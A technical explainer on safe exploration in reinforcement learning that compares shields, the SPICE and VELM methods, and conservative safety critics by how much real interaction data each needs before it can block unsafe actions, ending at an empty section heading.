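# How much real-world data safe reinforcement learning needs before it can constrain actions

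## What an agent must learn before an unsafe action can be blocked

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a machine from taking unsafe actions while it is still learning. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trying actions and observing the results. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a robot's body and the room around it. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that it earns more reward. Experience usually comes in episodes, which begin in a starting state and end after a set number of steps or when an event such as a fall ends the run.

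The same action can have different results. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid, with wind from the southwest. If the drone chooses "north", it moves one cell north with probability p and one cell northeast with probability 1 − p. These numbers are transition probabilities, which the agent normally doesn't know at the start. Together with the states, actions and rewards, they make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

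To bring safety in, designers mark some states as unsafe and limit how often the agent may enter them. Each entry is a safety violation, and a Markov decision process with such a limit attached is a constrained one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out several ways to write the limit, of which two matter most here:

- expected number of steps spent in unsafe states per episode ≤ ξ
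- probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode ≤ ξ

The designer chooses the threshold ξ. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so a policy that averages 0.02 violations per episode has at most a 2% chance of committing any in an episode. This holds when later violations count as much as early ones, but many methods discount later violations. The probability is harder to optimise directly, so researchers often constrain the expected number instead.

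Neither formula specifies when the limit has to hold. Much of the field requires only that training end in a safe policy, and accepts crashes along the way. Safe exploration also requires all the intermediate policies to be safe, as Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) write in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. The agent may be bad at its task for a long time, as long as it is not dangerous. This property is much rarer. Wachi and colleagues list four representative online methods for avoiding a set of unsafe states, and only one has a guarantee that covers training.

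### Why one step of foresight is too little

Suppose a wheeled robot is rolling towards a ledge on a slippery floor. Its state consists of its distance from the ledge, in tiles, and its speed, in tiles per step. At each step it can speed up by one unit, hold its speed, or brake, which slows it by only one unit because the floor is slippery. It then rolls forward by as many tiles as its new speed. A distance below zero means it has gone over the ledge.

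Suppose the robot is 8 tiles away at speed 3 and the policy proposes to speed up.

| Step | Action | Speed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | speed up | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | brake | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | brake | 2 | −1 |

After speeding up, the robot is still on the floor with 4 tiles left, so a one-step check allows the action. A two-step check also allows it. Only a three-step check shows that no later choice can save the robot. The one-step check doesn't reject every action until the robot has 1 tile left at speed 3, when it is too late to stop. If the robot had held its speed at step 1, it would have had 5 tiles left and needed 3 of them to stop.

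A method's safety horizon is the number of future steps it checks. States like the one in the second row, which are not yet unsafe but from which the agent can no longer avoid a violation, have many names. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls them irrecoverable, and its argument depends on the assumption that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the time it needs to brake to a halt determines that number.

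The amount an agent must learn before an unsafe action can be blocked is not always small. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) uses a toy model of a gas turbine whose combustion chamber hums, and the humming damages the machine if it grows too strong. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level, and the controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05. If the fuel level starts at 0.9, the humming keeps growing for seven more steps, to almost ten times its starting value, even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can. Damage may therefore be unavoidable even when the current reading looks harmless.

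A long horizon does not help if the predictions are wrong. If the model behind the robot's three-step check wrongly assumes that the brakes take off two units of speed per step, speeding up looks safe, because the predicted robot stops with 2 tiles to spare. A learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action is called a one-step model, and the gap per step between its predictions and what really happens is the model error. To look several steps ahead, a method feeds the model's predictions back into it, so the errors accumulate. A longer horizon therefore catches more mistakes in principle but makes each forecast less reliable.

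### The circularity

The obvious way for the robot to learn how well its brakes work at speed 4 is to brake at that speed, before it can know whether doing so is safe.

Hans and colleagues observed that in practical applications it is hardly possible to write a function in advance that scores the safety of each action, so the agent has to learn one from exploration data it has already collected. The function may rest on a model, or it may be a safety critic, a neural network that estimates from experience how likely an action is to end in a violation, as in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). In both cases, the agent has to collect its first data before it has a function to judge whether its actions are safe.

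A network that learns danger purely from outcomes needs examples of bad outcomes. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) raises this objection to earlier work on learned risk functions, which requires repeated visits to error states; the paper's examples of these states include helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. A dynamics model can predict a fall that has never happened if an engineer has marked "over the ledge" as unsafe and the agent has learned on open floor how the robot rolls and brakes. Thomas and colleagues give this as their main reason for using models, but their algorithm still begins by collecting data with a random policy, and nothing checks whether those first actions are safe.

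Yang and colleagues consider it almost impossible for an agent to start with no data and no knowledge and never make a mistake, since trial and error is then its only source of information about which transitions are dangerous. Their method starts from a rough prior model that gives, for each state and action, a set of next states guaranteed to contain the true one. They use this model to compute a zone in which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever of those next states occurs. The agent explores only inside this zone, which grows as the data it collects shrink the sets of possible next states.

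All the data come from inside the safe zone, so the zone can provably grow only if those data also give information about what lies outside it. This requires assuming continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results, within a known bound. Gentle braking far from the ledge then gives the robot some information about harder braking nearer to it. An unseen patch of ice would violate the assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the zone can stop growing before it covers everything that is truly safe, because the agent cannot collect the data that would show the rest to be safe.

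### Three amounts of data, and the units they come in

"How much data does this method need?" can mean at least three things, and papers often run them together.

The data requirement can refer to three different amounts of real interaction, counted in steps taken in the actual environment. The first is the amount needed before any constraint applies, and the agent is unprotected during this period. The second is the amount needed before the constraint reliably keeps violations under the stated limit. A method can start blocking actions after a hundred steps using a very inaccurate model, but it will then allow some dangerous actions and block some harmless ones. The third is the amount the agent needs before its policy performs the task adequately.

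In one of their turbine experiments, Hans and colleagues used 324 transitions supplied by a teacher to learn a backup policy, the cautious policy that takes over when no known safe action is available. That was enough data for the agent to begin constrained exploration, and it explored safely. But the teacher's record was short and the backup policy was not as safe as it could have been, so the method rejected actions earlier than necessary and the agent explored a smaller area than it did with a hand-written backup. The final policy hardly suffered. With the better of two learning algorithms, it matched the optimal average reward of 1.166 in both experiments.

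The units also make comparison harder. A step is one action and its result, but it may last a second in one environment and a few milliseconds in another. An episode is a series of steps, and its length changes as the agent learns. In the tasks that Thomas and colleagues used, a violation ends the episode. Twenty episodes with a limit of 1,000 steps each could therefore contain 20,000 steps if the robot never falls over, or 400 if it falls after 20 steps each time.

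Methods that estimate transition probabilities by counting need enough visits to each pair of state and action. A grid with 100 cells and 4 actions has 400 pairs, so 50 visits to each would take 20,000 steps if the agent spread its visits evenly. In practice it needs more, because it passes through some cells constantly and hardly ever reaches others. The rarely visited cells next to a hazard may matter most for safety.

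The number of violations measures harm, not how much data an agent used. Thomas and colleagues plot each policy's return (its total reward) against the total number of violations so far. This makes sense if crashes are the main concern, but the chart doesn't show the number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues plot violations against steps. To convert one chart into the other, a reader would need to know how often the agent failed at each stage of training.

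### Steps that happen only in a model

An agent with a learned model can also practise inside it. In a simulated rollout, the agent starts from a state it has visited in the real environment and uses the model to predict the results of successive actions. Thomas and colleagues run 10-step rollouts, store real and simulated transitions separately, and train the policy on both. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) go further by letting the policy try possibly unsafe behaviour in rollouts while forbidding it in the environment.

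Simulated steps do not count as real interaction because a fall in a rollout causes no damage and reveals nothing new about the environment. The model can only recombine what the real data and the designer's assumptions have put into it. If the model's braking dynamics are wrong, even a million simulated steps will not correct them, and the robot may learn to drive off the ledge.

Most experiments in this field run in physics simulators or grid worlds, and the turbine was also simulated. A step therefore counts as real here if it happens in the environment where the agent's safety violations would occur, even if that environment is software standing in for hardware.

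### The shield that needs no data

Some methods constrain the agent from its first step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the classical version. A shield checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and replaces or forbids any action that could lead to a safety violation. In the classical version, people supply the model beforehand. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, but it must cover everything the environment might do.

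The computation treats safety as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. It works backwards from the unsafe states. It first marks every state from which the environment can force a violation in one step, whatever the agent does. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark. The shield permits only actions that are certain to avoid marked states. The computation has no fixed limit on how far it looks ahead, and it would mark the robot's state at 4 tiles and speed 4.

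Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93. The product of the safety rules and the tank model is a game with 602 states, which can be solved without interacting with any tank.

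A shield of this kind reduces two of the three amounts of data to zero, but not the third. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a shielded drone never collided with a building or with a second, hostile drone, but it still had to learn to deliver packages, in training runs plotted out to 120,000 steps. It learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone took.

Requiring absolute safety is often too strict. If every gust of wind has a tiny chance of causing a crash, a classical shield may block nearly every action. Probabilistic shields instead compute each action's risk, which is the probability of a violation within the horizon if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) shows one with a horizon of 15 steps and a risk limit of 5%. If every action exceeds the limit,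 the agent may take only the least risky one.

A shield that assumes the agent "behaves as safely as possible" after each action can let the total risk exceed its limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe a chain of four steps in which a risky action has a 10% chance of disaster each time and a safe action has none. With a limit of 10%, the shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could always choose safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action every time has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can guarantee a probabilistic limit without restricting some safe policies. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gets a strict guarantee by making the agent carry its remaining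 risk allowance from state to state, but the method requires knowing the safety-relevant transition probabilities.

A shield is only as reliable as the model it is given. If the model shows a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Building the model also takes considerable work, which Pranger and Könighofer name as one of the main reasons few practitioners use shields.

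### What can stand in for the missing data

A hand-built model or recorded data can substitute for early interaction. An agent that learns only from a fixed log never acts in the environment during training and so cannot damage it. But the log has to cover the situations that matter, and a log of careful driving, for example, contains few skids. Yang and colleagues point out that such data are often scarce in safety-critical tasks.

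In a simulator, the agent can crash on purpose. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train a safety policy in simulation, where they can reset the system to any state. They then freeze this policy and let it overrule a second policy that explores. They test the method on a balancing pole and a drone. Both fail if the agent does nothing, so an emergency stop would not keep them safe. Transferring the safety policy depends on the dynamics being much the same everywhere.

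The last substitute is a starting policy already known to be safe, such as an existing plant controller or one learned from demonstrations. The agent departs from it only when it can do so safely.

Each of these approaches relies on work done by an engineer, a past operator, or whoever checked the simulator. For many robots and vehicles, nobody has done that work well enough, so the agent has to gather at least some of the data itself. One response is to keep the shield and learn the model it needs, as SPICE does with a one-step model.

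## SPICE: a shield computed from a one-step model

SPICE (Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration) is a shield for agents that start with no model of their environment. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) presented it in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* as an alternative to safety critics, which can need many possibly unsafe interactions before they are accurate enough to filter actions. Anderson et al. claim that a shield covering the next k steps "only needs enough data to learn a single-step environment model".

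The claim makes sense because every transition is a training example for a one-step model. A thousand real steps give a thousand examples, whether the shield later covers two steps or fifty, and, as with any dynamics model, none of them has to be a violation. An agent learning directly whether five actions in a row end in a violation would have to carry out such sequences and observe the results, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

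The agent therefore learns the same one-step model whatever the horizon, but a longer horizon requires that model to be more accurate, which takes more data.

### From real data to a corrected action

In each round of SPICE, the agent acts in the real environment and stores every transition. SPICE then fits a one-step model to all the transitions stored so far, and the agent trains its policy on simulated rollouts in that model. These steps come from an existing method, model-based policy optimisation. SPICE also uses the model to compute a shield, which filters the agent's actions in the next round of real interaction.

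Suppose the agent is in state x₀ and its policy proposes the action u*. Working out all the safe actions from a complicated model, such as a large neural network, would take too long, so the shield first replaces the model with a linear approximation around x₀ and u*:

x′ = Ax + Bu + c + Δ

Here x is a state, u an action and x′ the next state. The matrices A and B and the vector c come from the model. Δ is an unknown error whose components each lie between −ε and ε. For the shield to be reliable, ε has to cover both the error of the learned model and the error from treating it as linear.

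The shield then computes a weakest precondition from the safety condition. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. Dijkstra (1975) introduced the idea in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* to derive correct programs. If a program adds 1 to its input and the output must be greater than 0, the weakest precondition is that the input is greater than −1. Requiring an input above 5 would also guarantee the result, but it would needlessly exclude inputs such as 0. In SPICE, the "program" is the linear model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

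The shield starts from the requirement that every state up to the horizon H be safe. It replaces the last state with the model's expression for it in terms of the previous state and action. For the unknown error, it uses the worst case, +ε where a positive error pushes the state towards the limit and −ε where a negative one does. It repeats this until the only state left is the current one, which the agent can observe. The result is a list of linear inequalities that the next H actions must satisfy.

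Finally, the shield looks for a sequence of H actions that satisfies every inequality and whose first action is as close as possible to u*. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. The later actions don't have to resemble what the policy would do, because they only show that the agent has some way to stay safe after the first action. The agent takes that first action, and the shield repeats the calculation in the next state.

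### A car close to the speed limit

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a car on a straight road. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v, and its action is an acceleration a:

- x′ = x + 0.1v
- v′ = v + 0.1a + noise, with the noise between −0.01 and 0.01

The speed limit is 1, the car is travelling at 0.9, and the horizon is two steps. The safety condition is therefore v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1.

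The shield removes v₂ first. In the worst case v₂ is v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01, so the condition becomes v₁ ≤ 1 and v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1. It then removes v₁, which in the worst case is 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01. This leaves two inequalities that contain nothing but accelerations:

- 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1, so a₀ ≤ 0.9
- 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1, so a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

The policy proposes an acceleration of 1, which violates the first inequality. The paper gives the shield's output as 0.8, the largest first acceleration that satisfies both inequalities if the car coasts at the second step (a₁ = 0).

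The answer assumes that the car cannot brake, which the example doesn't state. The paper's diagram shows the permitted pairs of accelerations as a triangle, which is correct only if neither acceleration can be negative. A car with brakes could accelerate by 0.9 and then by −0.1. That would satisfy both inequalities, and the shield would return 0.9.

Looking a second step ahead matters for the car without brakes. The table shows the highest speeds the car could reach if it coasts at the second step.

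| Shield's horizon | First acceleration | Worst speed after step 1 | Worst speed after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 step | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 2 steps | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In a second example, a robot moves in a plane and its actions are again accelerations. An acceleration changes the robot's velocity at the next step but its position only at the step after that. If the designers define safety by position, a one-step shield can't correct the action, because the inequality for the first step doesn't contain it. The shield needs a horizon of at least two steps.

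The robot's safe region also has a corner, because the robot is safe wherever x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1. A set of linear inequalities that must all hold can describe either area but not their union. The number of ways to move between areas grows exponentially with the horizon, so instead of checking them all, SPICE solves one quadratic program per area, each requiring the robot to stay in that area for the whole horizon. This rules out some safe routes, but the areas overlap where x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1, so the robot can move into the overlap and then, in a later calculation, continue into the other area.

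### Ten real episodes per update

SPICE starts with no model and therefore no shield. The agent collects its first data with a random policy, and nothing stops it from entering unsafe states. Anderson and colleagues allow for this in their definition of safe exploration, which limits the probability of unsafe behaviour for every policy except the initial one.

The SPICE experiments used 10 real episodes for each model update, followed by 70 simulated ones before the next. From the second round on, the shield filtered the real episodes with a horizon of five steps.

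The SPICE paper doesn't give the length of an episode. Its ten benchmark tasks come from *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and Abhinav Verma, which capped episodes at 100 steps in six tasks and 200 in the other four. If SPICE kept those caps, the unprotected period lasted at most 1,000 or 2,000 real steps, depending on the task. Training in the earlier paper ran for between 100,000 and 400,000 real steps, so the unprotected period would be at most 1% of a run of that length. The earlier method could shield the agent from the start, but it needed a model of the environment in advance.

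The researchers chose to start the shield after ten episodes. They did not test whether five would have been enough or report the model's error when the shield started. So the experiments show that a shield can start after about this much data, but not that its predictions were already accurate enough for the guarantee the researchers prove.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that a cautious initial model, which the agent refines as data come in, could close the gap at the start. Yang and colleagues take a similar approach, starting from a rough prior model. Anderson's dissertation, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (2023), describes a successor to SPICE that requires the user to supply either a safety critic and a backup policy or a dataset from which to build the first model.

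Other shields built on learned dynamics have similar trouble early in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. Its shield allowed some violations early in training, before those estimates matched the real errors, and prevented all violations afterward.

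### What the safety theorem requires

Suppose the model "fails" whenever the real next state differs from the predicted one by more than ε, and let δ_M be an upper limit on the probability of a failure at any state and for any action. Theorem 1 in the SPICE paper then guarantees that, after i shielded steps, the agent is in a safe state with probability at least

(1 − δ_M)^i

for i up to the horizon H. The proof is short. If the model has not failed, the real states stay within the errors for which the shield allowed, so the inequalities hold in reality and the agent is safe. Each step passes without a failure with probability at least 1 − δ_M, and multiplying over i steps gives the bound. The argument covers all the states along the way as well as the last one.

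When the theorem's assumptions hold, SPICE can fail only if its model is wrong. A policy trained to respect a cost limit can also fail by taking actions that its own model predicts are unsafe.

One of those assumptions is that the linear approximation is sound, meaning that its error range contains the model's prediction for every action and every state the agent could reach within the horizon. SPICE computes the approximation around the current state and the proposed action, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it is accurate only in a relatively small region. An agent that moves fast can leave that region within five steps, so the algorithm does not reliably satisfy the theorem's assumption.

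The other assumption is that a safe sequence of actions exists every time the shield looks for one. The paper's main text requires only that the agent start in a safe state, but the appendix adds this stronger condition. The proof needs it because an agent can start safe and still run out of safe options. Even with a perfect model, a two-step check let the robot on the slippery floor speed up into a state that was not yet unsafe but from which it could no longer stop. The assumption excludes such cases, so the theorem doesn't show that a horizon of five steps, or any other number, is long enough for a given task.

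When no safe sequence exists, SPICE hands control to a simple backup controller, which cannot always prevent a violation.

### The failure rate a model can afford

The theorem can be turned around to find how good the model has to be. Suppose the designers want the agent to stay safe over H steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They need (1 − δ_M)^H ≥ 1 − δ. Taking the H-th root of both sides and rearranging gives

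δ_M ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H)

For small δ this is roughly δ/H, so doubling the number of steps halves the failure rate that the model can afford.

The table below uses δ = 0.05, which means a 95% chance of staying safe. The last column gives the number of fresh test transitions the model would have to predict without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below the limit.

| Steps H | Highest tolerable failure rate | Test transitions without a failure |
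|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 60 |
| 5 | 1.0% | about 290 |
| 10 | 0.51% | about 580 |
| 30 | 0.17% | about 1,750 |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 5,800 |

These test transitions are needed in addition to the data used to fit the model, and the numbers are underestimates. The calculation treats transitions as independent, but successive steps of one episode resemble each other. The test also measures the average failure rate over the situations it includes, while the theorem needs the limit to hold at every state and for every action. Even so, the data requirement still depends on the horizon. The agent needs no new kind of data for a longer horizon, but verifying the guarantee takes about six times as much data for 30 steps as for 5.

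Anderson and colleagues print a different formula in the main text of their paper:

δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H − 1)

This formula is wrong. It doesn't follow from Theorem 1, and it agrees with the correct limit only when H = 1. At H = 5 and δ = 0.05, it would accept a model that fails on about 98% of steps. For such a model, the theorem guarantees only a probability below two in a billion that all five steps are safe. The formula also tolerates more failures as the horizon grows, when it should tolerate fewer. It appears in the published conference version too, and Anderson repeats it in his dissertation. The theorem and the algorithm are unaffected because neither uses the formula, but a reader who used it to decide how much data to collect would stop far too early.

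Episode length is another reason to aim for a low failure rate. The exponent in the theorem counts steps the agent takes, and an agent takes many more steps in an episode than the shield looks ahead. If a safe sequence exists at every step, the same argument extends to a whole episode. A model just good enough for a 95% guarantee over five steps then guarantees only about 36% over a 100-step episode, and about 13% over 200 steps. These are lower bounds, and the true figures may be much better because a failure far from any unsafe state does no harm. But the last row of the table is the relevant one for a 95% guarantee over a 100-step episode, even if the shield looks only five steps ahead.

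### A large error bound leaves few actions

Choosing a larger ε makes the model fail less often, because fewer of its errors exceed the bound. This lowers δ_M without any new data, but the shield has to allow for larger errors and so permits fewer actions.

In the speed-limit example, the car's speed is 0.1 below the limit. With ε = 0.01 and two steps, the allowance for noise takes up 0.02 of that gap. With ε = 0.05 it takes up the whole gap, and the shield forbids a car without brakes from accelerating at all. A longer horizon has the same effect, because the allowance is the horizon H times ε. At ε = 0.01, a five-step shield permits an acceleration of at most 0.5, and a ten-step shield permits none. With eleven steps, no sequence of actions passes the check, although the car could coast and would probably be safe for a long time.

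Brakes don't always solve this problem. Suppose the car had to keep its speed between 0.9 and 1. A driver would correct each small deviation as it happened. SPICE instead looks for one fixed sequence of actions that works for every possible run of noise, so it does not account for later corrections, even though the shield runs again at every step. The accumulated noise therefore has to fit between the two limits, which is possible for five steps if the car starts at 0.95, but not for six.

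The speed example is also mild because its errors only add up, whereas in other systems they multiply. If a deviation grew by a factor of 1.8 at every step, as the humming in the gas turbine of Hans and colleagues does at a constant fuel level of 0.9, the five-step allowance would be about 22 times ε instead of 5 times. In such a system, a small improvement in the one-step model can make a large difference, and a poor model may leave the shield unable to permit any action.

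The horizon in SPICE is therefore a compromise. Anderson and colleagues chose five steps because shorter and longer horizons could both lead to more violations in their tests.

Model accuracy also affects how well the agent performs its task. A second theorem in the SPICE paper bounds how far the shielded policies fall short, on average, of the best safe policy. The bound grows with the difference between the model and the real environment, because the policy trains on simulated episodes, and with the share of actions that the shield changes. A shield that compensates for a poor model with a large ε therefore slows learning, and the agent may need more real interaction before it performs the task well.

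### The same data with a longer horizon

SPICE's horizon is short largely because it uses a linear approximation. VELM, a later method that Wang and Zhu describe in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, avoids that approximation and can look further ahead using one-step data. Like SPICE, it learns a one-step model from real transitions and leaves the first round unshielded. It fits the model by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula made of basic arithmetic, sines and cosines that matches the data. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, for example, it found that the cart's position increases by 0.02 times its speed at each step.

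VELM can use such a formula to compute the region of states that a simplified copy of the agent's neural policy could reach over the entire task, and it checks that this region contains no unsafe states. The neural policy may act as long as the predicted next state, including its error range, stays inside the verified region. Otherwise the simplified controller takes over. VELM sets ε to the largest error in the data collected so far and fits a new model only when a real transition falls outside the predicted range.

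On ten tasks, six of them from the SPICE benchmarks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. On the cart and pole, SPICE's shield changed 81% of the agent's actions, and VELM's changed 12%. Wang and Zhu blame SPICE's linear approximation, which they think causes both needless interventions and missed dangers. That is plausible, especially because the gap was large in strongly nonlinear tasks. But the two methods also differ in how they fit the model and in what they do when they reject an action, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

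VELM supports the claim that one-step data are enough for a shield with a long horizon. It also assumes that a fairly compact formula built from familiar operations describes the environment, which is reasonable for a pole on a cart but much less so for a robot hand holding a wet sponge. VELM still needs an accurate model. Its safety theorem has the same form as the one for SPICE, (1 − δ_M)^t after t steps, except that t now runs to the end of the task. Wang and Zhu follow it with an even more lenient variant of the faulty formula, with exp(H) in place of exp(H − 1). By the correct calculation, a task of 200 steps with a 95% guarantee needs a model that fails on fewer than about 1 in 3,900 steps.

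## Neural methods that learn danger from violations

SPICE and VELM both require a person to choose the form of the model in advance. SPICE treats the dynamics as roughly linear around the current state, and VELM searches for a compact formula. Neither form suits a robot that steers by camera, because each state is an image and no short formula predicts the next one. End-to-end neural methods avoid this choice by training a network to learn from experience which actions are dangerous. The network can take almost any sensor reading as input.

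Safety critics can also look further ahead than SPICE's five steps. A shield that simulates each step accumulates errors, whereas a safety critic gives each action a single risk estimate without simulating the steps in between. The estimate takes equally long to compute whether the violation is two steps away or two hundred. The agent only needs a signal when it fails, so nobody has to write a formula for the unsafe states or describe how the robot moves.

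Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tested such a critic on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Using overhead camera images, the robot had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. Their method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, though with only three runs per method. Writing SPICE's linear inequalities for the pixels of a camera image seems impractical.

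### How a conservative safety critic works

Bharadhwaj and colleagues published one of the best-known safety critics in 2020. After each action, the agent records whether the next state was a failure (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and a failure ends the episode. The critic's estimate for taking action a in state s is Q(s, a). Training moves it towards this target:

c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action the current policy would take there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later failures less weight. If the action led straight to a failure, the target is 1. Otherwise it is the critic's estimate for the next step, multiplied by γ. This is a Bellman update, the standard way in reinforcement learning to work out long-term consequences from single steps.

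The robot on the slippery floor sped up 8 tiles from the ledge, braked twice and fell. The first update teaches the critic only that the second braking action ended in a fall. The second update passes that information back to the first braking action, with an estimate of 0.99 if γ is 0.99. Only the third update reaches the decision that mattered, speeding up, with an estimate of about 0.98.

A critic network trained on little data can easily underestimate danger, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a second term to the training objective. It raises the danger estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. These effects cancel out when the policy chooses actions the agent has already tried, but unfamiliar actions get a higher estimate than the data alone would support. The researchers tried three strengths for this term, from 0.05 to 5,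 and found almost no difference in performance.

The critic then filters the agent's actions. The policy samples an action, and if the critic's estimate is above a threshold, it samples another. In practice, if 100 sampled actions are all above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. The estimates are also used as a penalty in the policy's training, so it gradually stops proposing dangerous actions.

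The threshold depends on how often the agent has been failing:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − recent failure rate)

With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and no recent failures, an action passes only if its estimated probability of failure is at most 0.0003. If the agent has recently failed in more than 3% of episodes, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. Early in training, the filter therefore mostly picks the candidate with the lowest estimate out of 100, and the critic producing those estimates has learned very little.

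*Safety Guided Policy Optimization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) objects that resampling has no upper limit on the number of tries. The cap of 100 solves that problem, but the chosen action is then no longer guaranteed to be acceptable. Resampling also finds only actions that are already likely under the policy. If the policy almost always accelerates, even 100 samples may not include hard braking.

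### Why the critic needs violations

If the agent has never failed, c is 0 in every record, and a critic that estimates zero for every action satisfies the Bellman update perfectly. The extra term still raises the critic's estimates of danger for new actions, but the critic cannot distinguish new actions that end in a fall from new actions that are safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept this and write that an agent learning purely online has to fail a few times.

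Failures also become rarer as the agent improves. An agent that fails in 3% of episodes produces one example of failure about every 33 episodes. Episodes in these experiments last up to 500 steps, so up to 16,700 steps can pass between failures.

A delay between the mistake and the violation makes the risk harder to estimate, because the outcome also depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If the robot on the slippery floor speeds up at 10 tiles instead of 8, it can still stop in time, but only if it brakes at every step from then on. If it holds its speed for a single step first, it goes over the ledge. The same action in the same state can therefore end safely or in a violation, so one trajectory doesn't show how risky the action was. Kim and colleagues point out that a critic needs several long trajectories from a given state and action to estimate the risk without much bias.

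Two of the tasks that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used have this kind of delay. A simulated vehicle crosses a maze with traps, starting with 25 health points and losing one for each step it spends in a trap. It fails only when it has no points left, which may be 25 steps after it entered the trap. At other times, it drives into a trap and out again without failing. The researchers also tried a version in which the critic received a signal at every step inside a trap, which they describe as strictly easier.

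Kim and colleagues avoid the long chain of updates by training separate networks to predict a safety cost 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 steps ahead. Each prediction is linear in the action, so a quadratic program can find the nearest acceptable action, much as in SPICE. If no action keeps all five predicted costs acceptable, the method drops the prediction furthest ahead and tries again. They report that, in simulation and on a wheeled robot, the method satisfied its constraints with less interaction than the methods they compared it with. However, it needs a graded cost, such as the distance to an obstacle, not just a signal after a crash.

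### Up to 250,000 steps before failures became rare

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their critic on five simulated tasks: two mazes with traps, two block-pushing tasks for a robot arm, and one task in which a four-legged robot has to walk without falling. The walking robot started with a controller that could already keep it standing. The critic cut the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some of those methods also eventually got close to zero failures, but took longer.

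The average number of failures per episode fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. That is at most 250,000 real steps, and fewer if many of the early episodes ended in failure. SPICE probably started its shield after no more than 2,000 steps, but that is when it could begin blocking actions, not when the agent had become as safe as required. The critic filtered actions from the first episode, but its network was untrained, so it gave little protection at first. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times, which the researchers attributed mainly to the critic's errors early in training. Anderson and colleagues later compared a critic of this type with SPICE on ten control tasks.

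The paper also proves an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update, but the bound is too loose to say anything about these experiments. One of its terms is

√(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how much the policy may change in one update and ε_C measures how much the change can affect the risk in any state. With the paper's settings (δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99) and its worst-case value of 2 for ε_C, this comes to about 2,800. The deliberate overestimate lowers the bound, but by 200 at most if the estimates stay between 0 and 1. A probability is never above 1 anyway. A further theorem limits the total number of failures over training, but the limit grows with the number of possible states and actions, which is infinite in tasks with continuous positions and speeds. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

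### Pretraining on recorded violations

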